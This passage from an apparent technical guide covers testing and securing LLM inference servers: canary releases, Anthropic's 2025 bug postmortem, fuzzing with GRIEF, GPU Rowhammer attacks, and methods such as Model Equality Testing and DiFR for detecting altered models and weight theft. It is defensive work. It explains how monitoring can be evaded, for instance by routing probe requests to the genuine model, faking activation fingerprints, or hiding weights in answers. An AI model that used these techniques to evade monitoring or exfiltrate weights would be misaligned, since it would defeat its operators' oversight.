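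The next step is a shadow deployment, in which the new version processes copies of live requests but users never see its answers. Anthropic tested its probe-based misuse classifiers this way for a month. Shadow deployment tests the new version on requests that nobody thought to include in the golden set, but it requires running both versions at once. If the model can take actions such as sending emails, the operator has to block them in the shadow copy so that they don't happen twice. Conversations are harder to test because the user's second message responds to the old version's answer, not the new version's.

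In a canary release, a small share of users receives the new version's answers. Google Cloud Skills Boost, Google's training site, has an exercise in which TensorFlow Serving runs two image classifiers with the same input and output formats. The exercise splits traffic between ResNet50, which stands in for the production model, and ResNet101, which stands in for the canary.

A canary release reveals large problems faster than small ones. Suppose a service handles 100 requests a second and sends 1% of them, or 3,600 an hour, to the new version. If 0.5% of requests normally fail, the new version should produce about 18 failures an hour, with a standard deviation of about four. A version that doubles the failure rate would produce about 36, which is easy to notice. One that raises it to 0.6% would produce about 22, which is within normal hourly variation.

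If the canary does badly, the operator rolls back by returning all traffic to the old version. Rollback is fast only if the old version is still available and somebody has decided in advance which results call for it. The operator also needs a dated record of every other change, including new drivers, server settings and routing rules.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic was already using evaluations and canary groups when three infrastructure bugs began to make Claude's answers worse in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes the incident in unusual detail.

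The first bug appeared on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing system began sending some shorter requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers being prepared for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

These percentages understate how many people the bug affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. Some users repeatedly got poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

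The same bug was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. If requests were routed at random, 18 golden requests sent during Anthropic's worst hour would have had a 95% chance of triggering the bug at least once. Reaching the same chance would have taken about 1,700 requests on Bedrock and at least 750,000 on Vertex AI.

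The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third bug dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. Two parts of the calculation used different precision, 16 bits and 32 bits, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip.

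Because of this fault, a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault could also come and go depending on which calculations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. The same golden request might therefore have passed one minute and failed the next.

| Bug | Models affected | Start | Published share of requests | Fix |
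|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour | New routing from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Out-of-place tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | None | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | None | Rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3), and later a precautionary one for Sonnet 4 |

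Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may miss a bad token along the way. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Such evaluations can easily miss a fault that affects fewer than one request in a hundred.

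The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Canary groups probably helped little, because they are designed to test a new version and this change redirected traffic among existing servers.

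Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also replaced the approximate method for finding tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient, and planned to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

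Outsiders can't verify the figures, or Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. But the account is fairly credible because it is unflattering. The second bug could easily have been mistaken for tampering.

### Load tests and saturation

Operators test inference stability by sending artificial traffic to a server and measuring how it performs. NVIDIA's AIPerf does this for language models. It measures delays from the client's side and, according to NVIDIA's *Server Metrics Collection*, also reads the server's metrics every 333 milliseconds. It takes its first reading before the warmup begins but leaves the warmup out of its summary.

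The server's metrics help explain the delays that clients experience. For vLLM,

total latency ≈ queue time + prefill time + decode time.

If only the queue time grows, requests are arriving faster than the server can start them. Longer prefill times suggest longer prompts, and longer decode times suggest longer answers or slower steps.

A server is saturated when it can't finish requests as fast as they arrive. Suppose ten requests arrive per second and the server can finish nine. After a minute, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait about seven seconds. After ten minutes, 600 are waiting and the delay exceeds a minute. A one-minute test would make this server look slow but usable, although its delays would keep growing while the traffic continued.

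NVIDIA lists these signs that a server is reaching its limits:

| Server | Signs of saturation |
|---|---|
| vLLM | More requests waiting over time; KV cache over 90% full; any eviction of a running request |
| SGLang | A growing queue; token usage, its measure of memory in use, above 90% |
| TensorRT-LLM | High queue time |
| Triton | More pending requests over time; GPU memory use close to the total |
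| Dynamo | Many requests waiting for their first token |

NVIDIA gives no number for "high" or "many", so the operator needs a baseline from lighter loads. High GPU memory use is normal when Triton runs vLLM.

Setup mistakes can leave a test without server metrics. Triton publishes its metrics on a separate port, so the tester may have to give AIPerf the address. TensorRT-LLM's own server does not publish metrics in the Prometheus format unless the operator turns this on. If AIPerf can't find the metrics, it gives one warning and continues without them.

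The pattern of test traffic also affects the result. One of NVIDIA's sample runs allows up to 400 requests in progress at once, and after reaching that limit it sends a new one only when another finishes. A server that slows down therefore receives requests less often, and its queue can never exceed 400. Real customers don't wait for each other, so an overload test should send requests at a chosen rate, however slowly the server responds.

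AIPerf estimates percentiles by counting how many requests fall into broad latency ranges, so the results can look more precise than they are. NVIDIA's sample output includes 19 completed requests with a mean latency of 13.7 seconds and an estimated 99th percentile of 31.8 seconds. Only one of the 19 took more than 30 seconds, so the percentile is little more than a guess at how long that request took.

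### Long runs and deliberate faults

A short load test can't reveal a slow memory leak, where a program keeps taking memory without releasing it. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran a seven-billion-parameter model in six configurations for 36 hours each. For the three main runs, they raised the request rate until throughput stopped growing, then set the load at 85% of that maximum.

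Users would have noticed almost no change over the 36 hours. vLLM's median latency rose by about 2%, and the other measures of speed and failed requests barely changed. But memory use grew in every configuration, by 1.8 kilobytes an hour for vLLM alone, 31 for a simple PyTorch server, and 157 for Triton running an older vLLM engine. Even 157 kilobytes an hour adds only about 110 megabytes in 30 days. Cotroneo and Cukic found that the rate depended on the combination of Triton and the engine version, so the growth doesn't show that Triton itself leaks.

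Trends like these need careful statistics because each memory reading is almost the same as the one before. If *ρ* is the correlation between successive readings, *n* readings contain about as much information as

*n* × (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

independent ones. Readings every five seconds for 36 hours give *n* = 25,920, but with *ρ* at 0.99, they are worth only about 130. An operator who ignores this will see trends in random fluctuations.

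Thirty-six hours is still a short test for a server that runs for months, and the steady test traffic lacked the bursts of a real service. An operator can extend the test with little extra effort by recording the memory use of live servers between restarts.

Operators can also cause faults deliberately, preferably on a spare server. They might stop a process, cut the connection to the model repository or slow down a GPU, then check that traffic moves to healthy machines and that the right alarm goes off. Hardware errors are harder to imitate. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected errors into individual GPU instructions while language models were running and measured how vulnerable each type of instruction was. The system detects some of these errors, while others silently corrupt the output. Operators can use the detected errors to test error alarms and the silent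 ones to test whether the golden requests catch wrong answers.

### GRIEF: faults between users

Isolation between requests can fail only when several are active, so a golden request on an idle server won't test it. An ordinary load test may also miss a failure if it measures delays but doesn't check the answers.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, describe a tool called GRIEF that looks for these failures in vLLM and SGLang. Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that break it. Many fuzzers send malformed data, but GRIEF sends valid requests and varies how they overlap:

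1. It creates a trace, a timed list of events in which clients send requests, cancel them or disconnect.
2. It changes the trace by shifting the timing, adding or removing events, or joining parts of several traces.
3. It runs the trace on a live server and looks for crashes, stalls, extreme delays and corrupted answers. It keeps traces that cause anomalies or put the server under unusual pressure, and changes them further.
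4. It replays suspicious traces under controlled conditions to rule out chance.

The replay has to distinguish corrupted answers from the small rounding differences that batching causes. GRIEF finds the first token that differs between the original answer and the replay. It then calculates

Δ = ln *p*(replay token) − ln *p*(original token),

using the probabilities from the replay. If the original token is still among the leading candidates and Δ is small, GRIEF treats the difference as harmless. For probabilities of 46% and 44%, Δ is about 0.04, and rounding could easily have reversed the order. For 95% and 0.1%, it is about 6.9, which points to a real fault.

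Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each server with a small language model. Their paper, from May 2026, reports 15 vulnerabilities, of which developers had confirmed 10 and two had CVE identifiers. In July, Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, where most of the team works, gave newer totals of 16 vulnerabilities, 10 confirmed and four with CVE identifiers. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to only 13:

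| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 7 | 7 | Another request changes a user's answer |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 | One client stalls everyone else |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 | The server process stops |

The clearest example is the slowdown of a vLLM server whose eight clients normally waited about 12 milliseconds for a first token. Another client then began sending the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the eight clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds, and after that none did. The server reported no errors, and its speed returned to normal as soon as the repeated requests stopped.

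The attacker's request added work for the CPU, which coordinates the GPU. The operating system kept pausing vLLM's main loop, which all requests depend on, so the GPU sat idle between steps. An alarm for high GPU use or failed requests could therefore have missed the stall, but a golden request with a ten-second time limit would probably have caught it within minutes.

The crash occurred while SGLang was serving a model with LoRA adapters, small add-ons that customise a shared model for different tasks. GRIEF found it in about two minutes. The trace had 53 events, and the crash required four conditions at once: a nearly full KV cache, prompts of mixed lengths, requests for several adapters and a burst of requests for one of them. SGLang handled each condition when it occurred alone. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the log entries just before it were mostly normal.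 Without the full trace, an operator might have blamed the wrong client.

### Did one user's text reach another?

The most serious claim about GRIEF's findings, and the least certain, is Brachfeld's statement that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. VulDB's *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, the original report of the flaw now called CVE-2026-7141, claims that vLLM reuses blocks of its KV cache without erasing them. According to the report, text from an earlier conversation could influence another user's answer or appear in it word for word.

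The paper's experiments show this flaw changing a model's answers, but do not show it leaking conversations. Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model school mathematics problems in three conditions: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the flaw. In one problem, a woman receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 when given the problem alone. With the trigger request, it left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials.

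Another of the paper's examples is weaker. The model calculated the correct answer, 20, then kept rechecking its work until the text was cut off. The paper records the corrupted answer as 40 because the scoring program took the last number it found.

When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same. They concluded that the flaw doesn't behave like direct text leakage. The experiments on CVE-2026-7141 don't demonstrate a leak. The leak Brachfeld mentions may have come from another of the 16 vulnerabilities.

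The existence of this flaw is disputed. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, says that the proposed patch did not fix the issue and quotes a third party who thinks ordinary batching could explain the changed answers. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, still marked the entry as disputed after an update on 25 August.

The evidence is mixed on whether leftover text or rounding caused the wrong answers. The normal request running alongside did not change the answers, which suggests that the trigger had an effect of its own. But if leftover text were corrupting the answers, different trigger texts should probably have had different effects. Rounding could also produce the same wrong answer ten times if the requests formed the same batches each time. Running the trace in vLLM's batch-invariant mode would help to distinguish the two. If the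 wrong answers disappeared, rounding would be the more likely explanation.

An operator can test for leaks more directly by putting a different random code in each test user's prompt, running the requests together and searching every answer for other users' codes. This would catch text that leaks word for word, but not a leak that only changes the model's reasoning.

### Using the results for security

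Stability tests give the operator a more trustworthy baseline than live traffic because they can run on a fresh server with approved files and artificial requests. If a server passes 99% of its golden requests in a load test but only 94% in production at the same load, the operator knows that traffic volume alone doesn't explain the difference and can start comparing files, routing and hardware. Tests may also show that memory growth of 157 kilobytes an hour is normal for a particular server, in which case the operator should investigate if it grows by a gigabyte in an hour.

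Testing can also reveal faults before an attacker finds them. Any customer able to send vLLM a particular valid request could have caused the 47-minute stall, without a stolen password or a large network of machines. Once operators know about such a request, they can install a fix, restrict the settings that cause the problem, or give untrusted customers separate servers. They should then add the trace to the tests for every new version.

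Traces that reliably stall or crash a server also need protection, because anyone who obtains one can use it in an attack. Zhao and colleagues left the exact triggers out of their paper for this reason. An operator should limit who can read such traces and keep them away from the servers they can break.

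## How can an operator tell that the served model has been altered, replaced or stolen?

An operator can look for changes in a model's files, its copy in GPU memory, or its answers. Checking the files is exact and takes little compute, but it covers only what is on disk. Checking the answers covers whatever model is running, but the check has to allow for rounding differences that change even an unaltered model's answers under load.

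### Checksums and signatures

Both weaknesses of Triton's checksum agent have standard remedies. One is to use SHA-256 instead of MD5, because nobody has managed to construct two files with the same SHA-256 checksum.

A digital signature protects against an intruder who can change the list of checksums along with the model. The person who approves a model signs its checksum with a secret key, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key before loading the file. An intruder can't sign an altered file without the secret key, which should be kept on another machine. The server also needs a list of permitted versions, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

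Both checks should cover everything that affects the answers, including the tokeniser, the configuration and the operator's fixed instructions to the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with modified instructions, which a checksum of the weights alone would not have detected. Grok's developers blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

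File checks also don't cover what happens after loading. The server copies the weights from the file into GPU memory, often converting them to a different number format or splitting them across several GPUs. The file can then stay intact for months while the copy in memory changes.

### What one flipped bit can do

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used an effect called Rowhammer to change a model's weights in GPU memory without altering its files. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and reading one row many times in quick succession can flip bits in nearby rows. An attacker who can run programs on the same GPU as the model may therefore be able to damage the model without permission to read or change it.

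The attack worked on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Lin and colleagues could flip eight bits in the four memory banks they tested, but none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. They used four of those flips to damage five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The table shows the effect of flipping a bit in a weight's exponent, which sets the size of the number, and of flipping one in its digits.

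| Classifier | Accuracy before | After a flip in the exponent | After a flip in the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The flip in the exponent made the classifiers useless, since random guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time. The flip changed the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1, which multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and far outweighs the numbers around it.

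These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each of which hit a different weight. An attacker would need fewer, because the classifiers had lost over 99% of their original accuracy on average after eight. But two of the four flips changed bits in a weight's digits and did almost no harm, and none could reach the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

The attack also required the attacker and the victim to take turns on one GPU, their software to reuse freed memory immediately, and the card's error correction to be off. Lin and colleagues say that dividing a GPU into NVIDIA's hardware partitions, or giving one customer the whole card, would prevent this version of the attack.

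Damage on this scale is easy to notice, since almost any golden request to the classifier would fail. TERMon's range checks, which caught badly damaged models, would probably catch it too. A backdoor is more worrying because a model with one can pass every golden request. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research on ordinary processors in which bit flips gave a model a backdoor.

An operator could look for subtle damage by calculating a checksum of the weights in GPU memory just after loading and recalculating it every hour. Lin and colleagues mention checksums among the defences that other researchers have proposed. A checksum would catch a single flipped bit, even a harmless one, but not an intruder who controls the server and makes the checking program report the old value.

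### Error-correcting memory and GPUThor

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware find and correct errors. On the A6000, it can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. In the GPUHammer tests, turning ECC on used about 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. All the flips in those tests were single-bit flips, so ECC would have corrected them. NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence.

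In September 2026, the same University of Toronto group showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that ECC is no longer enough on some cards. Their new attack disturbs the memory much more intensely. On an A6000 with ECC off, it flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer and 758 for the best attack in between. With so many flips, some land in the same 16-byte block. Across four types of card, the group found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three, which ECC may fail to detect.

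With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error stopped the GPU until somebody reset it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. Lin and colleagues also gained administrator rights on the machine despite ECC, partly because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error, and a program can use the damaged data in that time. An attacker with administrator rights could replace the model or switch off the monitoring.

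ECC is still worth having, partly because it produces evidence. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, and an operator can read the count with NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool. Single flips are far more common than double flips, so a sudden rise in corrected errors on a shared card would probably come before the first crash, though a failing memory chip could cause the same rise. Keeping untrusted programs off any card that serves a valuable model is a more dependable protection.

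GPUThor's four cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) all use GDDR6 memory. Many large language models run on GPUs with a different type of memory, such as the A100 and H100, and neither paper shows bit flips on those GPUs.

### Model Equality Testing

Customers who use a model through somebody else's interface and operators who rent one from a cloud company can't inspect its files or memory, so they can judge it only by its answers.

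*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for whether a served model has been altered or replaced. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Without a trusted copy, the tester can compare the interface's current answers with its earlier ones to look for changes over time.

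The test uses maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that also detects drift in prompts. Here the similarity *k* between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. For answers to different prompts, *k* is zero. With *N* reference answers *P* and *N* interface answers *Q*, the statistic is

MMD = [Σ *k*(*p*, *p*′) + Σ *k*(*q*, *q*′)] / (*N*(*N* − 1)) − 2 Σ *k*(*p*, *q*) / *N*²,

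where the first two sums cover pairs of different answers from the same source and the last covers all mixed pairs. Suppose that, for one prompt, two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two interface answers match at 15, and one of each matches at 11. The statistic is then 12 + 15 − 22 = 5. As with drift, shuffling the answers between the two groups shows whether chance could explain a value that large.

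In laboratory tests, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer, to look for watermarks and quantization (storing a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory). At a false-positive rate of 5%, their method had a median true-positive rate of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When they replaced the whole model with another, the method detected every swap except those between closely related Llama models, of which it caught about three-quarters.

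The test also detected fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. After one pass through 1,000 examples, it caught the change more than half the time. This was true when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester may notice a change without knowing what it was for.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, even though the test accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures, and Perplexity failed every test. The answers from its version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than $1.

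Those results describe the services as they were that summer, and they don't show that anyone meant to deceive. A provider may have quantized the model or made a mistake in the sampling settings. The size of the difference in answers was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on programming problems, so different answers aren't necessarily worse. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

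*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On one service, answers from the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on two sets of questions. According to the paper, a pass does not prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

### Tracking log probabilities

Model Equality Testing discards useful information, because an answer shows which token the server generated but not how probable the other tokens were. Some interfaces also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues use these to look for changes with a request whose prompt is the single letter "x" and whose output is one token.

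The log probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. If *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in an earlier group of requests, *b*ᵢ is its average in a later group, and *n* is the number of different tokens, then

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 one day and −0.35, −1.80 and −3.35 the next. The differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15, so *S* is 0.20. Whether that is unusual depends on the server's normal variation, which the operator can estimate by shuffling the two groups again.

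A one-letter prompt can be enough to detect a change to a model, because most changes affect many weights at once and therefore alter the response to almost any prompt. The method could also help detect backdoors, since training one into the model would probably shift the log probabilities returned for the prompt "x", even though it doesn't contain the trigger. Chauvin and colleagues did not test backdoors, and the method can't reveal one that was already there when tracking began.

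They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, and compared it with Model Equality Testing and a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model scores higher than one between two samples from the original. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly requests |
|---|---|---|
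| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while Model Equality Testing needed half to be removed. Log-probability tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much less sensitive to LoRA training, whose first step changed the weights of one model about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the algebra questions, so its clearest advantage over them is its lower cost.

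The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Each laboratory comparison used ten requests from before a change and ten from after, so an operator on that budget would wait several hours for a result. Sending a request every minute would still cost less than $9 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the live monitor was far less sensitive than the laboratory tests and may have missed many small changes.

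Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not share details, although one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 seems to have been trivial, since the probabilities stayed the same but the text of the tokens changed, which suggests an adjustment to the tokeniser.

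The method can't distinguish a new model from a new driver or a different GPU. It can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, and a dishonest provider could recognise the one-letter requests and send them to the original model. It also needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method for endpoints that don't return them, using only the first token of each answer.

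Operators have fewer of these difficulties with their own servers. They can expose log probabilities only to the monitoring system and keep a separate baseline for each type of hardware.

### Rerunning requests with DiFR

Outside tests use requests that the tester made up. An operator with a trusted copy of the model can check answers that customers actually received. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this by repeating the server's random choices. Their main method, Token-DiFR, has four steps:

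1. The server records the prompt, the answer, the sampling settings and the random seed.
2. A verifier, preferably on a separate machine, passes the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. It can process all the tokens together, as in prefill, which is usually three to five times faster than generating them.
3. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to reproduce the noise that the server added to the logits. It then finds the token that it would have chosen and measures how far the served token falls short.
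4. It averages these shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with the range from servers known to be working properly.

If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *g*ᵢ is its noise and *T* is the temperature, each token's total is *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ. The score for the served token *s*, when the verifier would have chosen *v*, is

δ = (*z*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*z*ₛ + *T* × *g*ₛ).

If the served token matches the verifier's choice, δ is zero. If the verifier's choice has a total of 12.40 and the served token has 12.37, δ is 0.03, and rounding could easily have reversed their order. A served token with a total of 9.10 gives a δ of 3.30, which is much harder to explain by a benign cause such as rounding. The method caps very large scores so that one odd token can't dominate the average.

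Many different answers are plausible at temperatures above zero, but when the verifier used the same seed as the server, over 98% of its tokens matched those from honest servers. Karvonen and colleagues compared this method, Token-DiFR, with a simpler check that measures how probable the served tokens were without using the seed. An altered model could pass the simpler check after a small adjustment to its temperature, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

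They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The table shows roughly how many output tokens they needed for reliable detection.

| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights quantized from 16 bits to 4 | About 300 | 2 to 4 |
| KV cache quantized to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4 to 20 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | Not detectable |

Token-DiFR needs so many tokens because a slightly altered model usually chooses the same token as the original. Activation-DiFR needs fewer because it compares activations, the numbers computed inside the model, which can differ even when the chosen token is the same. The server compresses its activations at each token into a short fingerprint with a formula it shares with the verifier, and the verifier recalculates the fingerprint from the trusted copy. But the server has to run extra code and send the fingerprints,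 and these don't show whether it sampled the tokens honestly. An intruder could write an arbitrary answer, run it through the genuine model and produce matching fingerprints.

Token-DiFR can also find faults like the ones in Anthropic's 2025 incident. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose 1% of tokens at random from the leading candidates, ignoring the model's probabilities. The method detected it easily with Llama 3.1 8B. With the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mildest version was not detectable from the average score when the baseline included several kinds of hardware, but it became detectable when rare large deviations were given more weight.

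The choice of baseline affects these results. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, answers from the Hugging Face software differed from vLLM's about as much as answers from a server with an 8-bit KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left Hugging Face out of their main baseline for that model. An operator also has to decide which differences are acceptable, and a broader baseline makes small changes harder to find.

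A systematic fault affects most answers, so an operator can detect it cheaply by checking a small random sample. An operator with 60 groups of servers could check 10,000 tokens from each, or 600,000 in all. Karvonen and colleagues say generation costs a few dollars per million tokens, so this would cost no more than a few dollars. Random sampling can easily miss a change that affects only rare requests. If a backdoor gives one customer a false answer, a verifier that checks 1% of answers has only a 1% chance of checking that one.

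Customers can use Token-DiFR too, but only if the weights are public. At a temperature of zero there is no random noise, so they don't need the provider's seed. But a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for requests at that temperature. The method also needs adapting for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Karvonen and colleagues propose an adaptation but have not tested it.

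### Limiting weight theft through answers

An intruder who controls an inference server might try to steal the model. A limit on outbound connections blocks the obvious route, but the server still has to send answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in those answers for an accomplice to collect. Unlike copying a model by querying it, this would give the accomplice the original weights.

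Their defence uses the same comparison as Token-DiFR. The gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server reruns a secret random sample with a trusted copy of the model. If an answer contains a token that would be very unlikely under honest processing, the system flags the answer for the security team.

The defence leaves the intruder few choices of token. A server that could send any of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens could convey up to 17 bits with each one. If normal rounding differences could have produced only two tokens at a position, the choice between them conveys at most one bit, and if only one token is plausible, it conveys nothing. If two tokens are plausible at 2% of positions and only one is plausible everywhere else, the answers can carry at most 0.02 bits per token on average without risking detection.

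Rinberg and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. Suppose an answer has ℓ tokens and the filter leaves room for at most *τ* bits per token. The accomplice's chance of recovering *n* secret bits from the answer then exceeds that of a blind guess by at most

(2^(ℓ*τ*) − 1) / 2ⁿ.

A 1,000-token answer with *τ* = 0.1 has room for 100 bits, so the chance of recovering 120 bits is about one in a million.

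In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information an intruder could send out undetected to less than 0.5% of what it would be without verification, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day would take about a day without verification and more than 200 days with it. Verification protects smaller models less. At 5 gigabytes a day, which is 0.5% of that traffic, an intruder could steal a 60-gigabyte model in 12 days.

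The paper gives two different false positive rates. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower. For every million harmless items checked, that is the difference between 10,000 false alarms and 100.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The intruder has no route out except the answers, so they can't encode data in response times or carry away a disk.
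- The verification server is honest, and nobody can alter the logs.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which answers the system will check.
- Every answer that leaves the data centre corresponds to a logged prompt.

Without the third assumption, the intruder could hide everything in unchecked answers. If the intruder can't tell which answers will be checked, even light checking stops a hurried theft. When an operator checks 1% of answers, an intruder who sends 500 conspicuously altered ones has about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) that none of them is checked.

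The intruder can instead send very little at a time. Individual answers may then look normal while small deviations add up over months. An operator who tests the total every day will eventually get a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026) addresses this with statistical tests that stay within their false-alarm limit however often the operator checks.

None of this helps if somebody copies the model from the repository or a backup. File-access records and limits on large outbound transfers are more useful there, since a model's weights are hard to move in one piece unnoticed. If the operator suspects another company is serving a stolen copy, they can use Model Equality Testing to compare the suspected copy's answers with the original's. A close match would support the suspicion but not prove it, and fine-tuning the copy would weaken the match.

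### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums and signatures | Model files and a protected list or key | Very low | Changed or unapproved files | Changes after loading; a model that was harmful when approved |
| ECC and its error counts | A GPU with ECC | About 6.5% of memory and 3–10% of speed on an A6000 | Flipped bits in GPU memory | Some multiple flips; changes made by software |
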